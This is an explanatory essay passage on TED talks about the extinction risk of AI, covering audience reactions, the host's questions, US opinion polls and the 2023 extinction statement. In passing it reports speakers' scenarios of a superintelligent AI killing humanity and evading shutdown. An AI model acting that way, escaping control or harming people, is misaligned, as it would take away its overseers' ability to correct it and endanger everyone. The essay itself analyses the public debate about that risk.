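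Before Yudkowsky spoke in 2023, the audience had watched GPT-4 at work, heard about its foolish mistakes and listened to a proposal for a global agency. Bostrom had to establish in his own talk that AI mattered. Yudkowsky could leave that out, probably mainly because the earlier speakers had already done it.

The speakers after Yudkowsky changed the mood again. He had asked countries to join in banning large training runs. A few minutes later Wang, the head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, argued that the United States and its allies must adopt AI for military use faster than their adversaries. Khan then closed the session by presenting an AI classroom tutor. Anyone who stayed to the end heard about extinction as one of several possibilities.

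According to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, the host told the audience he had invited Yudkowsky only days before, to add an even more urgent voice. TED's curators usually select and coach speakers months ahead, so the late invitation suggests they thought the programme needed more alarm, but it is only weak evidence that they shared Yudkowsky's view.

### The host's questions

Anderson ended his 2017 conversation with Russell by saying, "I really, really hope you figure this out for us." In his earlier questions, about rewritten goals and a shutdown rule, he had accepted that there was a problem and tested Russell's solution.

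He was more wary with Yudkowsky. After asking how and why an AI would kill people, he said that some people in the AI world feared Yudkowsky could be "a very destructive figure" because his views might lead him to support extreme measures. He did not say that he shared this fear. He closed by saying that Yudkowsky was far from the only person calling for some kind of international reckoning.

Anderson's other remarks that day suggest that he still took the danger seriously. He told the audience that AI was as significant as the arrival of the internet, and he asked Brockman, the optimist, why there wasn't "a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging". His challenge to Yudkowsky was about the remedy. He had been gentler with Russell because Russell proposed a research programme, which posed no obvious danger, whereas Yudkowsky had just said that countries should be willing to risk a war.

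Anderson put a similar question to Altman at TED2025. He read out a question ChatGPT had written for him, which asked who had given Altman the moral authority to reshape the destiny of the species. This was a change from 2017, when Anderson had hoped that an expert would solve the problem on everyone's behalf.

### Reports from the room

MediaPost described the audience of nearly 2,000 as normally enthusiastic but this time "a little anxious". They laughed nervously at Brockman's remark about Viagra spam. In *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, Leberecht (2023) reported seeing "astonished faces" as Yudkowsky spoke and thought many in the audience were committed optimists about technology.

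People who later watched the recording disagreed about why the audience laughed during his talk. Some heard nerves or disbelief, and others thought the audience was laughing at his jokes. Several described an enthusiastic standing ovation at the end, while Cool Hunting reported only a handful of people standing for Brockman. People may stand because a speaker is brave or visibly distressed, so the ovation doesn't show that the audience expected to die.

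Witnesses also misremember what they hear. Leberecht quotes Yudkowsky as declaring, "We're all going to die," but in the talk Yudkowsky said this would happen if we actually tried to align a superintelligence in real life. Leaving out that condition turns a warning about a course of action into a prediction. Yudkowsky did say a little later that he expected everyone to die, so Leberecht's version conveys his mood fairly, though it leaves out his argument.

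In the best-known report from the hall, Axios wrote that most people raised their hands when asked whether AI excited them, and that most did so again when asked whether it scared them. These answers don't show that most of the audience felt both, though they are often read that way. If 60 per cent raised their hands each time, as few as 20 per cent might have raised them both times.

A show of hands at a dinner the next day gave a different result. When the host asked about 150 guests whether they were "only concerned" about AI, one person raised a hand. About half raised a hand for "only excited". If half the audience in the hall had also been only excited, no more than half could have been scared. The dinner guests may have been keener on AI than other attendees, and people in both rooms could see how their neighbours voted. Both counts show that excitement was common, but only the dinner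 count shows that hardly anyone in the room was concerned without also being excited.

### What the public thought

Opinion polls give a better picture of the wider public, particularly when a pollster repeats a question. Monmouth University (2023) asked Americans in April 2015, a month after Bostrom's talk, and again in January 2023 how worried they were that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race.

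| Poll of US adults | Date | Subject of the question | Worried, concerned or agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | April 2015 | AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 44% |
| Monmouth University | January 2023 | The same | 55% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 46% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% |

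The 11-point rise in the Monmouth polls is probably real. With samples of 1,005 and 805 people, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about five points, or a little more after weighting. The share who were not worried at all fell from 27 to 16 per cent. Opinions of AI's effect on daily life hardly changed, so the public had not become more pessimistic about everything to do with AI.

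ChatGPT had been available for about two months when Monmouth asked again, and 60 per cent of respondents had heard of it or something similar, according to AI Impacts. Monmouth's two polls were nearly eight years apart, so the increase could have started well before ChatGPT. The second poll came before GPT-4, the pause letter and TED2023, so none of them could have caused the increase.

Given the 2015 result, Bostrom's opening seems more apologetic than it needed to be. More than two-fifths of Americans were already at least somewhat worried about the outcome he expected people to call crazy. But about 30 per cent had not heard of AI, and people can tell a pollster they are worried about something they have never thought about before. Such people might still find a 16-minute talk on the subject far-fetched.

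The wording of the question affects these results, as it did in the surveys of researchers. YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults in April 2023 about the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. The Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*, found that 61 per cent saw such a threat, which can mean much less than extinction. The 15-point difference between the polls is due more to the questions than to any change of opinion between April and May.

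Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) also reports that two researchers surveyed Americans in 2021 and again in 2023 and found that confidence in AI's capabilities had grown. This removed one of the obstacles Harris had faced, since a listener who thinks machines can't do much has little reason to fear them.

The Pew Research Center has the most useful series of polls after 2023, although it asks about AI in daily life, not extinction. The share of people who said they were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was 50 per cent in June 2025. Opinion therefore changed little after August 2023, while AI improved enormously. Yudkowsky's audience in April 2023 watched him when public opinion was changing unusually fast.

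### TED's audience and TED's views

The people in the hall were far more enthusiastic than the public. In Monmouth's poll, only 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while about half the guests at the TED dinner were "only excited". The questions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Many of those who can afford a ticket work in technology or invest in it. Yudkowsky told the audience he had heard that people outside the technology industry were getting the point faster than people inside it. The polls are consistent with this, though no pollster asked both groups the same question.

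A TED speaker therefore has to address two audiences. An argument that persuades technology investors in Vancouver may be unnecessary for people watching at home, who are more likely to be worried already and less likely to know what a training run is.

View counts are weak evidence of what either audience believed. By January 2020 at the latest, TED's site had recorded about 5.0 million views for Harris, 4.6 million for Bostrom and 1.5 million for Russell. One person can watch a talk several times, and people also watch talks they expect to dislike. Harris already had a large following from his books and podcast, so his lead over Russell doesn't show that his argument was more convincing.

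A rise of 11 percentage points among roughly 260 million American adults is about 28 million people. Together the three talks had about 11 million views on TED's site, so even if every view had been a different American whom the speaker persuaded, those views would account for less than half of the rise. The talks also had viewers on YouTube, and they may have influenced journalists and other speakers, but most of the people who became worried must have got the idea elsewhere.

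### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Harris, Altman and Amodei signed. Bill Gates, one of the three outsiders Russell had mentioned, also signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, signed too. LeCun did not sign and has often called such fears exaggerated.

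The statement came out six weeks after Yudkowsky's talk and six weeks before TED released the recording on its podcast. The people in the hall had not seen it, but many who watched online had, and they may have found him less eccentric as a result. Tegmark spoke five months after the statement came out, by which time the president of the European Commission had quoted it in a speech.

The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI is good evidence that leading researchers and executives were now willing to say in public what Bostrom had expected people to call crazy. It is a poor guide to how many researchers agreed, because nobody drew a sample and there was no opposing statement for those who disagreed to sign. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent or at 90 per cent could both sign it in good conscience. This helped it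 attract signatures, but signing it did not mean endorsing Yudkowsky's view that death was the likely outcome.

### TED talks in 2024 and 2025

Speakers on the dangers of AI no longer begin by arguing that the subject isn't science fiction. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, spoke at TED2024, where, according to Axios, optimists crowded out the doubters. She opened *How to govern AI — even if it's hard to predict* by saying that non-experts tell her they don't understand AI, and that experts tell her nobody else does either. She assumed her listeners already thought AI was important but felt unqualified to have an opinion about it. She urged people not to let the technology or its makers intimidate them.

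Tristan Harris (no relation to Sam Harris), who campaigns against the harms of social media, reminded the TED2025 audience that he had warned about them from the same stage eight years earlier. He could point to a technology that everyone in the hall used and many regretted, which was a kind of evidence Bostrom had lacked. He was mainly arguing against people who think the current race to build AI is inevitable, whom Tegmark had also tried to answer in October 2023. Sam Harris had used that belief to create urgency in 2016, when he told his audience there was no brake to pull, but later speakers had to overcome it.

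Bengio began *The catastrophic risks of AI — and a safer path* at the same conference with a story about his young son learning to read and the pleasure a child takes in discovering what he can do. He wanted people to think about what they might lose before he explained how that could happen. This was close to the emotional response, in proportion to the danger, that Sam Harris had said was missing. Bengio also told the audience that he was a doer and not a doomer. Hardly anyone would have used the word "doomer" for an AI researcher in 2015.

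Some speakers still think the public underestimates AI. TED's playlist on artificial intelligence includes *The AI revolution is underhyped*, a 2025 conversation with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Unlike Bostrom, Schmidt was addressing people who had used a chatbot and concluded that they knew what AI could do.
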